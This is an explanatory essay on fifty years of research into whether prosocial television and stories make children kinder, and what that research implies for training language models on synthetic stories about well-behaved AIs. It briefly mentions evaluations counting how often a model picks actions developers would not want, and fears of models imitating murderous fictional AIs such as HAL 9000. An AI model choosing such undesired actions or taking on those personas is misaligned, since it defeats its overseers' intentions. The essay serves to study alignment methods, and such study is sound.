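# What research on prosocial media effects implies for shaping AI dispositions through training data

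## What does research on good examples in the media have to do with training AI?

Prosocial behaviour is conduct meant to benefit others, such as helping, sharing, comforting and cooperating. For more than fifty years, psychologists and communication researchers have tested whether people, most often young children, behave more prosocially after watching programmes or reading stories in which others do. AI developers now also ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave better when their training data contain more text about AI systems that behave well.

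The proposal for children is to change what they watch as well as how much. "It's about changing the channel," the Seattle paediatrician Dimitri Christakis said in eSchool News' *Study* (2013). Similarly, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) asked policymakers in January 2026 to fund child-centred media, and gave PBS Kids and Sesame Workshop, the producer of *Sesame Street*, as examples.

A month later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) made the matching proposal for AI in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they want developers to generate stories about admirable AIs and mix them into the training data. They themselves compare language models to children, who model their behaviour on real or fictional role models, and their theory predicts that language models will do the same. Nobody designed the research on children to test that prediction,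 so it isn't obvious whether it bears on it at all.

### How a language model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are typically billions of numbers that start out random. During training, software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

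Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Marks and colleagues explain why prediction teaches more than spelling and grammar. To continue "What is 347 × 28?" correctly, a model needs some procedure for multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. A persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can predict and speak as, and a pretrained model can produce many of them.

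A pretrained model cannot yet act reliably as an assistant, because it only continues documents. Developers turn it into one through post-training. They lay text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then train the model on sample answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on rewards for good ones. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and defines it as any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining and uses more specialised data, with some general text still in the mix.

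Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative sizes of the training stages, because its makers published all of their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, and then a short stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. For the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, including a day and a half for midtraining. Post-training took another nine days. A developer can therefore test different texts in many midtraining experiments in the time one pretraining run takes.

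Developers choose a mixture of text to train on rather than using the internet as they find it. Upweighting a kind of text means raising its share of that mixture by adding or repeating it, which many papers call "upsampling". Ettinger and colleagues illustrate repetition with a curve for web pages ranked by quality, in which the bottom 40% are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. They also raised the share of pages about science, mathematics and software, after training many tiny models on different mixtures to see which gave the best scores.

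Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, upweighted good examples by adding new documents instead. They used existing models to write synthetic documents, meaning texts that a model writes for use as training data. These documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries, were all about AIs facing a choice between good and bad conduct. For one of their models, they added 5 billion tokens of documents about good choices to 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, or about 1%, and kept the same ratio in midtraining. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 1% would be 59 billion tokens, roughly the length of 450,000 novels.

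Developers routinely upweight training data to improve a model's mathematics. The new idea is to use upweighting to shape the model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations.

### How researchers study the effects of media on people

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see different things and then measure what they do. *Positive Effects of Television on Social Behavior* (Mares, 1996) describes a typical example, published by Bryan and Walbek in 1970. Children watched a video of someone playing a game and winning counters that could buy a prize. In some versions the player gave some of the counters away, and in others the player cashed in all of them. Each child then played the game and won a fixed number of counters, and the researchers counted how many the child donated. Because chance alone decided which video each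 child saw, a difference in donations too large to be luck must come from the video.

This design is weak because it tests only whether a child copies one specific act, minutes later, in the same game. It therefore provides little evidence about transfer, the appearance of a learned behaviour in situations unlike those shown. Friedrich and Stein ran a harder test in 1975. They showed children episodes of the American series *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* in which friends reassure a character who fears that a fancy visitor will replace her, and then observed whether the children would help to mend another child's torn collage. Helping with the collage after watching friends reassure someone would be far transfer, whereas donating counters after seeing someone donate counters is near transfer at most. A programme would need to produce something like far transfer to make children kinder in general.

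Field experiments also use random assignment, but in ordinary life. *Modifying media content for preschool children* (Christakis, Garrison and colleagues, 2013) reports one with 565 Seattle parents. For six months, the researchers coached half of the parents to steer their three-to-five-year-olds towards programmes like *Sesame Street* and *Dora the Explorer* and away from programmes like *Power Rangers*. The parents kept viewing diaries and answered questionnaires about their child's behaviour. This is much closer to what a policy would look like, but it gives up some control. The researchers could not dictate what happened at home, and they relied on parents' reports of how their children behaved.

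In a correlational study, researchers ask how much prosocial television children already watch, rather than assigning them programmes, then measure how the children behave and calculate how closely the two are related. The result reflects what children ordinarily watch as they grow up, but it cannot show what causes what. Kind children may prefer kind programmes, or attentive parents may be responsible for both the viewing and the kindness.

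No single study of this kind settles much, so researchers combine the effect sizes of many studies in a meta-analysis. Mares pooled 185 effect sizes from 39 sources. Pooling reduces the influence of chance in individual samples, but it cannot recover unpublished results. Positive results are published more often than null ones, and this publication bias inflates pooled estimates.

The choice of comparison group also matters a good deal. Some of the studies in Mares's pool compare children who saw a prosocial programme with children who saw nothing or something neutral. Others compare them with children who saw aggressive cartoons, so the difference between the groups combines any benefit from the prosocial programme with any harm from the cartoons. Mares also counted self-control and weaker stereotypes as positive outcomes, in addition to helping and sharing, and conceded that groups in society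 disagree about which behaviours count as prosocial.

### What an effect size means

Studies measure kindness in counters donated, minutes of patience or points on a questionnaire. To combine them, researchers convert each result to the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of viewers − average of non-viewers) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

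Suppose, with invented numbers, that children who watch a prosocial programme perform 11 helpful acts a week on average and children who don't watch it perform 10. The number varies widely from child to child, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. Then d = (11 − 10) ÷ 4 = 0.25. Mares uses the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, in which 0.20 is small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large, so this effect is a little above small.

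The same result can also be expressed as a correlation or a probability. Correlational studies usually report r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For two groups of equal size, r = d ÷ √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.25 corresponds to an r of about 0.12. The chance that a randomly chosen viewer outscores a randomly chosen non-viewer is more intuitive. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, explains that when scores follow a bell curve, you can find this chance by dividing d by √2 and looking up the result in a table of the normal distribution. Here 0.25 ÷ √2 is 0.18, which corresponds to 57%, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For comparison, Wuensch uses the heights of young American men and women, where d is about 2 and a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time.

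At d = 0.25 the two groups overlap almost completely, so nobody could tell from one child's behaviour which programme that child had watched. The effect may still be worth having. Mares says a small change can be trivial or critically important, and a broadcaster that reaches millions of children has reason to care about a small shift in the average.

### Why a model's score is a different kind of number

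Experiments on language models usually report percentages. Tice and colleagues had an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, generate 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one that AI developers would want and one that they would not. The misalignment rate is the share of cases in which the tested model picks the undesired action. To check that the result did not depend on phrasing, the researchers put every question in eight formats with small differences in wording and answer order. Their error bars show how much the average varies across those formats.

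A drop of ten percentage points in that rate can't be compared with a d of 0.25 to decide which intervention works better, because the two numbers are on different scales. The d in a television study is a difference divided by the variation among people, whereas a percentage-point change isn't divided by anything, and there is no obvious divisor to use. Suppose a model's misalignment rate falls from 30% to 20%, and the rate varies across the eight formats with a standard deviation of two points. Dividing ten by two gives a "d" of 5, more than double the height gap between men and women. Cohen also devised a measure of the distance between two proportions, called h, which gives 0.23 for the same change and counts as small. Neither figure measures what d measures in a study of children, because the experiment has no population of models, only one model trained on each mixture.

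The nearest human equivalent would be to raise one child on good television programmes and one on ordinary ones, then give both the same 4,174 questions. Psychologists would not accept that design, since two children differ in many ways besides the television they watch. The design makes more sense for models because researchers can hold the architecture, the training procedure and nearly all of the data fixed, which is more control than any study of children has had. They still cannot tell from a single pair of models how much the result would vary if they trained both again, and repetition is expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at the rental price that Ettinger and colleagues assume. But a company may serve millions of users with copies of one model, so it needs to know the tendencies of that particular model.

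### The proposal to seed pretraining with good stories

The idea predates Anthropic's statement of it. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook asked for about $5,000 to generate many thousands of books about friendly AIs for future training runs to pick up. That corpus now exists, although Silverbook acknowledged when proposing it that any plan that depends on the internet being nice is already doomed.

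Marks and colleagues propose putting such stories directly into the training data, either in pretraining or in a separate midtraining stage, which Anthropic had already tried. They propose this partly because they worry that models take after the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also want to encourage traits that have no parallel in children's television: an AI should be comfortable with being switched off or modified, be honestly unsure about its own nature, and work well with many copies of itself. An exemplar is a real or fictional character whose conduct someone presents as worth imitating. Fiction offers few exemplars of these traits, so somebody would have to write them. Bolder versions of the proposal would add millions of stories, histories and conversations in which AIs help and protect people, and remove much of the hostile material.

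According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a short history of the idea, the paper *Language Models Resist Alignment* called this approach "not particularly cost-effective and feasible" and preferred larger datasets for the later stages of training.

The research on people can help decide the matter only if several conditions hold. The outcomes would have to be comparable. A child who gives away counters gives something up, whereas a model that picks the approved answer to a two-option question shows only which answer it rates as more likely, and it may not act that way when doing real work. The good conduct would also have to transfer to new situations, since a developer cannot write a story for every situation a model will meet. It would have to last through post-training, much as a lesson from television has to last for months after viewing. Finally, the model would have to connect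 the AIs in the stories with the assistant it later speaks as. Marks and colleagues expect this connection because post-training teaches the model early on that the assistant is an AI.

The condition most open to doubt concerns how the learning happens. Mares names two basic ways television affects people. They learn by observation how to do things and whether it is all right to do them, and they respond emotionally while they watch. A model that learns to predict stories could plausibly acquire something like what people learn by observation. But the emotional response has no obvious counterpart in adjusting parameters to predict the next token, and if that response accounts for most of television's effect on children, the analogy is much weaker.

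## How do people learn conduct by watching and reading about others?

The standard account of how people learn by observation comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Many earlier theorists held that people learn to imitate an act by performing it and getting a reward. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, objected that this can't explain a child who watches someone do something new, gets no reward, and first does it herself weeks later, because she must have learned it while watching.

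Bandura divides learning by observation into attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. Attention comes first, because people learn little from conduct they don't notice. They most often see the conduct of people they spend time with, and they pay attention to those who are likeable or whose methods seem to work. Bandura thought television held attention so well that viewers learn what it shows even if no one gives them a reason to.

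Retention means storing observed behavior in memory, as images or words. Someone who watches another person walk through a maze will remember the route better as "right, left, right, right, left" than as a series of pictures. Rehearsal also helps, even if only mental.

Reproduction turns the memory into action, which requires the component skills and sometimes the right body. A small child may know how to drive a car from watching others but be too short to work the controls. Motivation then determines whether a person who can perform the act does so. People go ahead if they expect a good result and hold back if they expect punishment or disapproval.

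If a child watches a programme that shows kindness and behaves no more kindly afterwards, the theory can explain this as a failure at any of its four steps. That is useful for working out what went wrong, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since a failure at some step can always explain the result.

Bandura thought that the basic process is the same for live demonstrations, films and verbal descriptions, so his account covers stories as well as television. Words can describe an almost endless variety of conduct, but he thought they often convey less information than a demonstration and hold attention less well, and that observers who lack conceptual skills may learn less from them. He also argued that observers learn rules as well as particular acts. In one kind of experiment, an adult made up sentences in the passive voice from a set of nouns. Children later made up sentences from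 different nouns with the adult out of the room, and their grammar shifted towards the adult's. Other researchers reported similar shifts in moral judgements and in willingness to wait for a reward. These results are some evidence that people apply what they learn to new situations, although changing the nouns changes the situation only a little.

### Learning an act and performing it

Bandura's best-known evidence is an experiment, published in 1965, in which he showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll, an inflatable figure that bounces back when hit. The film had three endings, and 22 children saw each. In one, a second adult gave the attacker sweets and praise. In another, the second adult scolded and hit him. In the third, nothing happened to him. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys, while observers counted how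 many of the attacker's acts and phrases the child copied.

Children who had seen the punishment imitated significantly less than the other two groups. When the experimenters then offered all the children treats for reproducing what the adult had done, the differences disappeared (*Breeding Violence on Television*, The Harvard Crimson, 1968). The children who had seen the punishment had apparently learned just as much as the others but had been holding back. Psychologists call learning how to do an act "acquisition" and doing it "performance."

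The result is less clear than textbooks suggest. Bandura reported that the effect of the endings came mainly from the girls, and there were only 11 girls in each group. With groups that small, finding no difference after the treats doesn't prove that the children had learned the same amount. Part of what they learned may also have been what the doll was for, since in a later replication, children who had never seen one were up to five times as likely to imitate as those who had.

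The distinction between learning an action and performing it matters for prosocial behaviour. The attacks on the doll were new to the children, so Bandura could measure whether they had learned them. Most four-year-olds already know how to share and comfort others, so a programme about sharing has to work mostly by influencing whether they share. Bandura treats this as a separate effect of example, in which other people's actions prompt observers to do something socially approved that they already know how to do. Asking children whether they understood the lesson therefore reveals little about what they will do.

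Whether people do what they have seen others do should depend heavily on how much they would have to give up, and there is some evidence that it does. White (1967), in *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, measured what children gave to charity in private, immediately and several days after they had watched a model give. When the children had a fair amount to lose, those who had only watched did not give significantly more.

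### Preaching and practising

Adults can try to teach children generosity by telling them to be generous or by being generous in front of them. Bryan and Walbek separated the two in their donation game by varying both what the player said and what the player did. Some children heard a player praise giving and then saw the same player keep all the counters.

The player's actions, but not the player's words, changed how much the children donated. The words did affect how favourably the children judged the player, so a researcher who had asked only for the children's opinions might have concluded that preaching works.

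Comparing children who watched a generous player with children who watched a greedy one can't show whether the generous player made children more generous or the greedy one made them feel free to keep their winnings. Bandura's theory allows for both, since it holds that people lose inhibitions when they see others do something dubious and suffer nothing for it.

A later experiment by Rushton had a similar result. According to Rowcliffe's *Children & Generosity*, Rushton tested 140 children aged 7 to 11, both immediately and after a delay, and found that watching someone donate was more effective than hearing about the importance of donating. But words may help when the speaker acts on them. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) varied whether a model taught children a strict or a lenient standard for rewarding themselves and, separately, which standard the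 model followed. Children kept to the strict standard most closely when the model both taught it and followed it.

Even the effect of example isn't dependable. In another experiment, 54 kindergartners and 54 sixth-graders won a small sum of money in a game and could give some of it to charity. Neither what the model said nor what the model did had a significant effect on their donations. The evidence is also culturally narrow. Blake (2016) knew of no earlier study that had tested whether children outside Western populations imitate altruism.

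### Absorption in a story

In these experiments, children watched an adult they hardly knew do something simple for a few minutes. Novels and television dramas, by contrast, have plots that people get lost in. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this state transportation. The reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the story, and the reader temporarily loses track of their surroundings and of facts that contradict the plot. Green and Brock predict that absorbed readers will come to believe what a story implies, even if no character states it, because absorption keeps them from arguing with it.

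Green and Brock measured readers' absorption in a story with a 15-item questionnaire about things like vivid images and wandering thoughts. Across their first three experiments, 440 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death. The more absorbed half of the readers liked the girl more and thought such violence more common (d of roughly 0.3 to 0.4). In the second experiment, readers also circled any passages that seemed false to them. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average, compared with nearly 11 for the others.

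These are correlations, and people who already think the world is violent may find a story about a murder more gripping. Green and Brock checked this in a side study of 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became in the story, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule out others.

The fourth experiment was a better test because it changed absorption directly. Students read a story about a starving boy and his dog, adrift on the ice, who each resist eating the other. Half read normally, and the other half looked for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. This second group was less absorbed, scoring 59 on a scale from 15 to 105, against 64 for the normal readers. They also agreed slightly less with statements about loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 out of 7, against 4.86 (d of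 about 0.34).

Hunting for words could also have made the story harder to follow. Green and Brock adjusted for this in two ways, and the difference in beliefs remained significant with only one of them. A more serious limitation here is that they measured liking and beliefs, such as whether people should lay down their lives for their best friends, but not how readers acted.

### Identification with a character

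Someone who identifies with a character sees events from that character's point of view and temporarily shares their goals and feelings. If identification drives a story's influence, that influence should depend on which character a person identifies with rather than on the story as a whole. Two people equally absorbed in a film about a thief and a detective could learn different things from it, depending on which of the two they identified with.

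People can identify with a character without approving of him. In another of Bandura's experiments, which the Crimson also describes, children watched a man called Rocky take all of Johnny's toys and food by force. When Rocky got away with it, most of the children chose him as the character they would rather be like. Yet all of them criticised him, calling him things like "mean" and "wicked". Some resolved the conflict by blaming Johnny for not sharing from the start. Wanting to be like a successful character is not quite the same as sharing his point of view, but the experiment shows that disliking a character's conduct doesn't reliably stop children from wanting to copy it.

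Green and Brock's results give identification only limited support. In their third experiment, they told some readers to immerse themselves in the murder story as if they were the victim's older sibling. These readers reported trying much harder to become the character than readers who had just paid attention, but they were no more absorbed and their beliefs were no different. Green and Brock also found that liking the characters could explain the link between absorption and beliefs for only one of the four beliefs they measured. Neither result is decisive, because readers who try to identify with a character may fail, and the sibling in this story does little that a reader could imitate.

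### Beliefs about what other people do and approve of

Perceived norms are a person's beliefs about what others do and approve of. A story can change these beliefs without changing the person's own opinion. Someone who privately dislikes littering may litter anyway because everybody seems to, and may stop after a popular serial convinces her that her neighbours object to it. Bandura's idea that other people's actions serve as social cues is similar, but perceived norms also include what people approve of and extend to people who aren't present. Researchers later tested the idea of perceived norms with a radio drama in Rwanda.

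On this account, it should matter who else is watching. When a whole village follows a programme, each viewer has reason to think the others have heard the same message, whereas someone reading a book alone does not. The account may also explain why actions have more influence than words in the donation game. A player who praises giving and keeps the counters shows that people approve of generosity but don't practise it.

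The accounts make different predictions about a story in which good conduct goes unrewarded. Suppose a nurse in a television drama reports a dangerous colleague and loses her job. Bandura's theory predicts that viewers will learn how to report a colleague but be less inclined to do it. If absorption matters most, the injustice may absorb viewers and leave them more convinced that she was right. If perceived norms matter most, the effect would depend on whether the other nurses support her or stop speaking to her.

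Absorption should work equally well whether a story is true or invented, and Green and Brock mostly found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made no difference. In their first three experiments, many readers had forgotten which label they had seen, but in the fourth all but 11 of 165 remembered it, and it still made no difference. Beliefs about norms should depend more on whether the story is true, because how people behave in an imaginary village is poor evidence of how they behave in a real one. Viewers might still treat a story as evidence if it seems realistic, and absorption and perceived realism tend to go together. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man's return to his college fraternity, and those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic. A study would have to vary absorption and realism separately to tell which was responsible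 for a story's effect.

The most practical disagreement is over whether one admirable character is enough to improve viewers' conduct. It may be if viewers imitate people they identify with, or if they respond with moral elevation, the uplifting feeling that witnessing great goodness can produce. But if viewers mainly learn what is normal, a story with one admirable character among selfish ones could make their conduct worse, because most of the conduct they see is selfish.

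## Do children behave better after watching prosocial television?

Children behave modestly better, on average, after watching prosocial television. The improvement is largest when researchers test children on the act they have just seen, and smaller when they test for general kindness.

### Three experiments from the 1970s

Lynette Friedrich and Aletha Stein's 1973 experiment is one of the few to follow children's self-control in ordinary play. They first observed four-year-olds at nursery school for three weeks to record their normal behavior. For the next four weeks, they showed the children *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, Batman and Superman cartoons, or neutral films. During and after those four weeks, observers recorded whether the children obeyed rules, kept at what they were doing and put up with waiting.

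Mares reports that the children who watched *Mister Rogers* showed more persistence and obedience. They were no better at waiting than the children who saw neutral films, but the children who saw the cartoons were significantly worse. Without the neutral films for comparison, *Mister Rogers* would have seemed to teach patience, when the whole difference came from the cartoons. Children from poorer families also became more cooperative after watching *Mister Rogers*, although a difference in one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than a difference in the whole sample.

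In *The Influence of "Sesame Street" and "Mister Rogers' Neighborhood"*, Coates, Pusser and Goodman (1976) also looked at everyday behaviour. They showed preschoolers 15 minutes of one of the programmes each day and observed them before, during and a week after the viewing period. Praise and affection increased among all the children who watched *Mister Rogers*, and only among those *Sesame Street* viewers who had started with poor social skills. But every child watched one programme or the other, so they may have become friendlier simply because they had got to know each other.

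In 1975, Joyce Sprafkin, Robert Liebert and Rita Poulos tested whether television could get children to help at a cost to themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Goals and the Media*, they randomly assigned first-graders to watch one of three programmes. One was an episode of *Lassie*, a drama about a heroic dog, in which a boy risks his life to save a puppy. The others were an episode of *Lassie* without a rescue and an episode of the family comedy *The Brady Bunch*.

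Each child then played a game, pressing a button to earn points towards a prize. The researchers also asked the child to listen to puppies in a distant kennel and to press a different button to call for help if the puppies seemed distressed. The sounds were recorded and grew louder and more intense as the game went on. The longer a child spent calling for help, the fewer points the child earned. Children who had seen the rescue held the help button for nearly twice as long as children in either other group.

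The ordinary *Lassie* episode makes this a good experiment because it shows that seeing a dog on television wasn't enough to make children help puppies. The children also gave up something they wanted in order to help. In White's experiment, by contrast, children with a fair amount to lose gave no more to charity after merely watching someone give. One possible reason is that the puppies' need was obvious. Mares points out that in most studies of altruism the children never meet the person they are supposed to be helping. But Sprafkin and colleagues tested whether children would help puppies immediately after watching a boy help one, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a classmate the following week.

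### Changing what families watch

In 1979, Sprafkin and Eli Rubinstein published a survey of what children watched at home, where no researcher assigned the programmes. Children aged seven to nine reported how often they watched each of 55 series, and their teachers and classmates reported how they behaved. Girls, good students and children of well-educated parents behaved more prosocially. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, heavy and light viewers of prosocial programmes hardly differed in their behaviour.

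Oene Wiegman and colleagues followed 466 Dutch children for three years and found no relation between watching prosocial television and behaving prosocially, or if anything a very slightly negative one. They also found that the children who watched the most prosocial television watched the most violence, because they watched the most television of every kind. A survey like this can't show much about what would happen if children watched the same amount of television but more of it was prosocial.

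In the Seattle trial by Christakis and colleagues, parents tried to replace violent programmes with prosocial and educational ones. The researchers did not ask them to reduce their children's total viewing time. The trial is the closest human counterpart to changing the mixture of a language model's training data while keeping the amount the same.

*Effects of eHealth Interventions on 24-Hour Movement Behaviors Among Preschoolers*, a review that covers the trial's sleep results, describes the coaching. A case manager visited each family at home, then followed up by phone and mail for 12 months. The first six mailings included DVDs with clips of recommended programmes. Families in the control group received nutrition advice instead, such as cutting down on sugary drinks, so they also got regular attention from the researchers. According to the review, the trial started with 617 children, and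 the behaviour results include 565 of them (92%).

After six months, the children in the coached families scored 2.11 points better on a questionnaire about social competence and behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.44). They scored 1.04 points better on the part about social skills and 0.68 points better on the part about aggression and defiance. The difference on anxiety and withdrawal was small enough to be due to chance.

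The confidence interval allows a rough estimate of the effect size, d. With about 280 children in each group, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 8 points, so d would be 2.11 ÷ 8, or about 0.26. If the researchers adjusted for the children's earlier scores, as trials often do, the true d would be lower, because the adjustment narrows the interval without reducing the spread of the scores themselves.

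The effects had hardly shrunk at 12 months. The overall difference was still statistically significant, according to MDedge's *TV content affects children's behavior over time*, although the difference in aggression was no longer quite significant. However, the case managers stayed in touch with the families for most or all of that time, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would outlast the coaching.

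The trial's greatest weakness is that parents rated their own children. A parent who has spent months replacing *Power Rangers* with *Dora the Explorer* may expect better behaviour and therefore see it. Parents in the control group, who were given advice about sugary drinks, wouldn't have the same expectation. The trial also can't separate the benefit of adding good programmes from the benefit of removing violent ones, since the families did both.

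Boys from low-income families gained the most, at 6.48 points, but the interval runs from 1.60 to 11.37, so the true gain could be anywhere from modest to very large. *Positive Effects of Prosocial Cartoon Viewing on Aggression Among Children* reports a similar pattern from an experiment in China, where a prosocial cartoon reduced aggression in the short term, especially among boys who were already aggressive. These programmes may help most the children who have the most room to improve.

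### What the meta-analyses found

Susan Hearold published the first large meta-analysis in 1986. It covered 230 studies from before 1978, with more than 100,000 participants aged 3 to 70. Igartua Perosanz (2008), in *La infancia construida*, gives Hearold's average effects as d = 0.63 for prosocial content and 0.31 for antisocial content. Mares gives a range of 0.26 to 0.54 for the prosocial outcomes. These figures are hard to compare with later ones because Hearold counted outcomes such as imagination and buying books.

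Mares's 1996 meta-analysis used a narrower set of outcomes. The table gives d separately for comparisons with neutral or no content (including surveys of heavy and light viewers) and for comparisons with antisocial content. The number of effect sizes is in brackets.

| Outcome | Against neutral, none or less | Against antisocial |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism (sharing, donating, helping, comforting) | 0.61 (25) | 0.56 (25) |
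| Positive interaction (friendly play, affection) | 0.27 (41) | 0.30 (14) |
| Self-control | 0.23 (12) | 0.53 (14) |
| Weaker stereotypes | 0.29 (26) | too few |
| All outcomes | 0.28 (104) | 0.40 (59) |

The overall figures are lower than plain averages of the rows above them, probably because larger studies counted for more.

An experiment by Wolf and Cheyne shows why the measured effect on self-control depends so much on the comparison group. They told boys aged seven and eight not to play with one very attractive toy, then left them alone with it. Boys who had seen a film of a boy obeying the rule typically held out for eight minutes, compared with five minutes for boys who had seen no film and three for boys who had seen a film of a boy breaking the rule. The good example therefore increased self-control by three minutes relative to no film, but the difference between the two films was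 five minutes.

Mares also differed from Hearold on whether good or bad examples have more effect. Hearold had found larger effects for prosocial content, but Mares concluded that violence had the stronger effect. She had compared her results with Haejung Paik and George Comstock's 1994 meta-analysis of 217 studies, which put the effect of violent television on aggression at 0.65. She suggested that violence is more vivid and perhaps more exciting to watch. *Social Goals and the Media* describes the two effects as reasonably close. Mares's comparison is shaky because the two sets of studies are different and measured different kinds of behaviour.

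In 2005, Mares and Emory Woodard published a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 5,473 children, covering positive interaction, aggression, altruism and stereotypes. Igartua Perosanz reports their overall effect as a correlation of 0.23, while Wilson (2008), in *Media and children's aggression, fear and altruism (Part 2)*, gives 0.27. Both correspond to a d of about 0.5, larger than Mares had found with either comparison in 1996, even though the two analyses probably share many studies. These disagreements are a good reason not to rely on the exact size of any of these averages. Igartua Perosanz also reports a correlation of 0.31 in experiments and 0.19 in surveys, so the effect is weaker where children choose what to watch.

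The analyses are more consistent about age. In 1996 Mares expected the youngest children to benefit least, because they have trouble following plots and understanding motives, but the oldest benefited least. Compared with neutral or no content, the effect was 0.31 for children aged five and under, 0.43 for ages six to ten, and 0.22 for ages eleven and over. Mares and Woodard found that the effect rose steeply from age three to a peak at seven and then declined. They also found larger effects among children from middle- and upper-class families, which is hard to reconcile with the Seattle trial, where low-income boys gained the most.

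A 2018 meta-analysis pooled 243 effect sizes from 72 studies and included media that people play as well as media they watch. People who used prosocial media behaved more prosocially, felt more concern for others and were less aggressive. The effects were stronger on behaviour towards strangers than towards anyone else. When the researchers separated types of prosocial behaviour, they found effects on helping and prosocial thinking, but none on donating or volunteering.

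This is surprising, because many of the early experiments measured donation, and Mares found her largest effect in those experiments. One explanation is that donating and volunteering usually require giving up more than helping someone pick up what they have dropped. Another is that the early donation experiments measured something narrower than generosity, since children could copy one act in the same game. Publication bias may also have inflated all of these averages.

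### When the test resembles the scene

Mares tested whether similarity matters by classifying effect sizes according to whether the programme had explicitly shown the behaviour that the researchers later measured. Across 117 of them, the correlation between this similarity and the size of the effect was 0.33. Videos made for an experiment, which usually show the exact act under test, had an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for real television programmes. Some experiments with prosocial segments from *Sesame Street* found significant effects only when the test resembled the scene on screen.

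This suggests that most of the impressive results are near transfer. Far transfer does seem to happen too. Studies of positive interaction usually observe whether children who watched a programme play more nicely at their own nursery school, and the effect is 0.27, less than half the effect on altruism. Hearold also found that antisocial behaviour spread to new contexts more readily than prosocial behaviour did.

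One reason may be that young children don't work out the general lesson. In an experiment that Wilson describes, children aged four to ten watched an episode of *Power Rangers* whose moral was that work should come before play. Most agreed that the episode had a moral, but only those aged eight to ten could say what it was, while the younger ones talked about the fighting.

Friedrich and Stein designed their collage experiment to test far transfer, but reviewers disagree about the result. Mares reports that watching the episodes had no effect on whether children helped, while Wilson reports that children who had seen the prosocial programmes were more helpful two or three days later, especially if they had also acted out the episodes with puppets. They could both be right if the puppets were responsible for most of the difference. In *Prosocial Television and Young Children's Behavior*, Stein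 and Friedrich studied how rehearsal of this kind affected what 73 kindergartners learned from such programmes and how they then behaved.

A larger experiment also suggests that watching alone achieves little. Friedrich's *The Effects of Prosocial Television and Environmental Conditions on Preschool Children* describes an experiment that assigned 13 classes in Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families, to four conditions. *Social Goals and the Media* gives the results after 20 episodes of *Mister Rogers* over eight weeks. Children who only watched changed little compared with children who saw neutral films. Those who also had related books and toys had more friendly encounters but also more aggressive ones, apparently because they became more active overall. Only the classes whose teachers added role play and named the kind acts aloud became friendlier without becoming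 more aggressive. However, each condition had only three or four classes, so one very good teacher could have shifted the result.

Later studies also found that programmes had larger effects when adults discussed them with children. Jerome and Dorothy Singer found that *Barney & Friends* had minimal effects in preschools unless adults talked about it and organised related activities. In an experiment with more than 7,000 children, *Freestyle*, a series meant to weaken stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, worked best when a teacher led a discussion of it. The effects were much smaller when children just watched it, and smallest when they could choose whether to watch it at home.

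Discussion doesn't help everyone. When Rubinstein and Sprafkin showed prosocial programmes to adolescents in a psychiatric institution, those who also discussed the themes became more aggressive. The researchers thought these adolescents were rebelling against adults who openly told them to be good, but could accept the same message from a programme that wasn't preachy.

### What researchers have counted as prosocial

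A pooled effect is only meaningful if the pooled studies measure roughly the same thing, and researchers have used "prosocial" to mean quite different things. Hahn, Kryston and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Prosocial and Antisocial Media Content and Effects*, examined all 346 studies published before 2021 on prosocial or antisocial content in narrative entertainment, and recorded which moral values each study's definitions relied on. Most definitions were about caring for others, but many also included fairness, loyalty, respect for authority or purity.

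Definitions of prosocial behaviour also vary within a single researcher's work. Igartua Perosanz notes that Mares and Woodard counted friendly play as prosocial. In a later chapter with other colleagues, Mares defined prosocial behaviour as benefiting someone other than the person who does it, which excludes friendly play because everyone involved enjoys it. *Toward Defining Prosocial and Antisocial Media Content in Terms of Intuitive Motivations* argues that a shared definition could help explain the field's inconsistent results.

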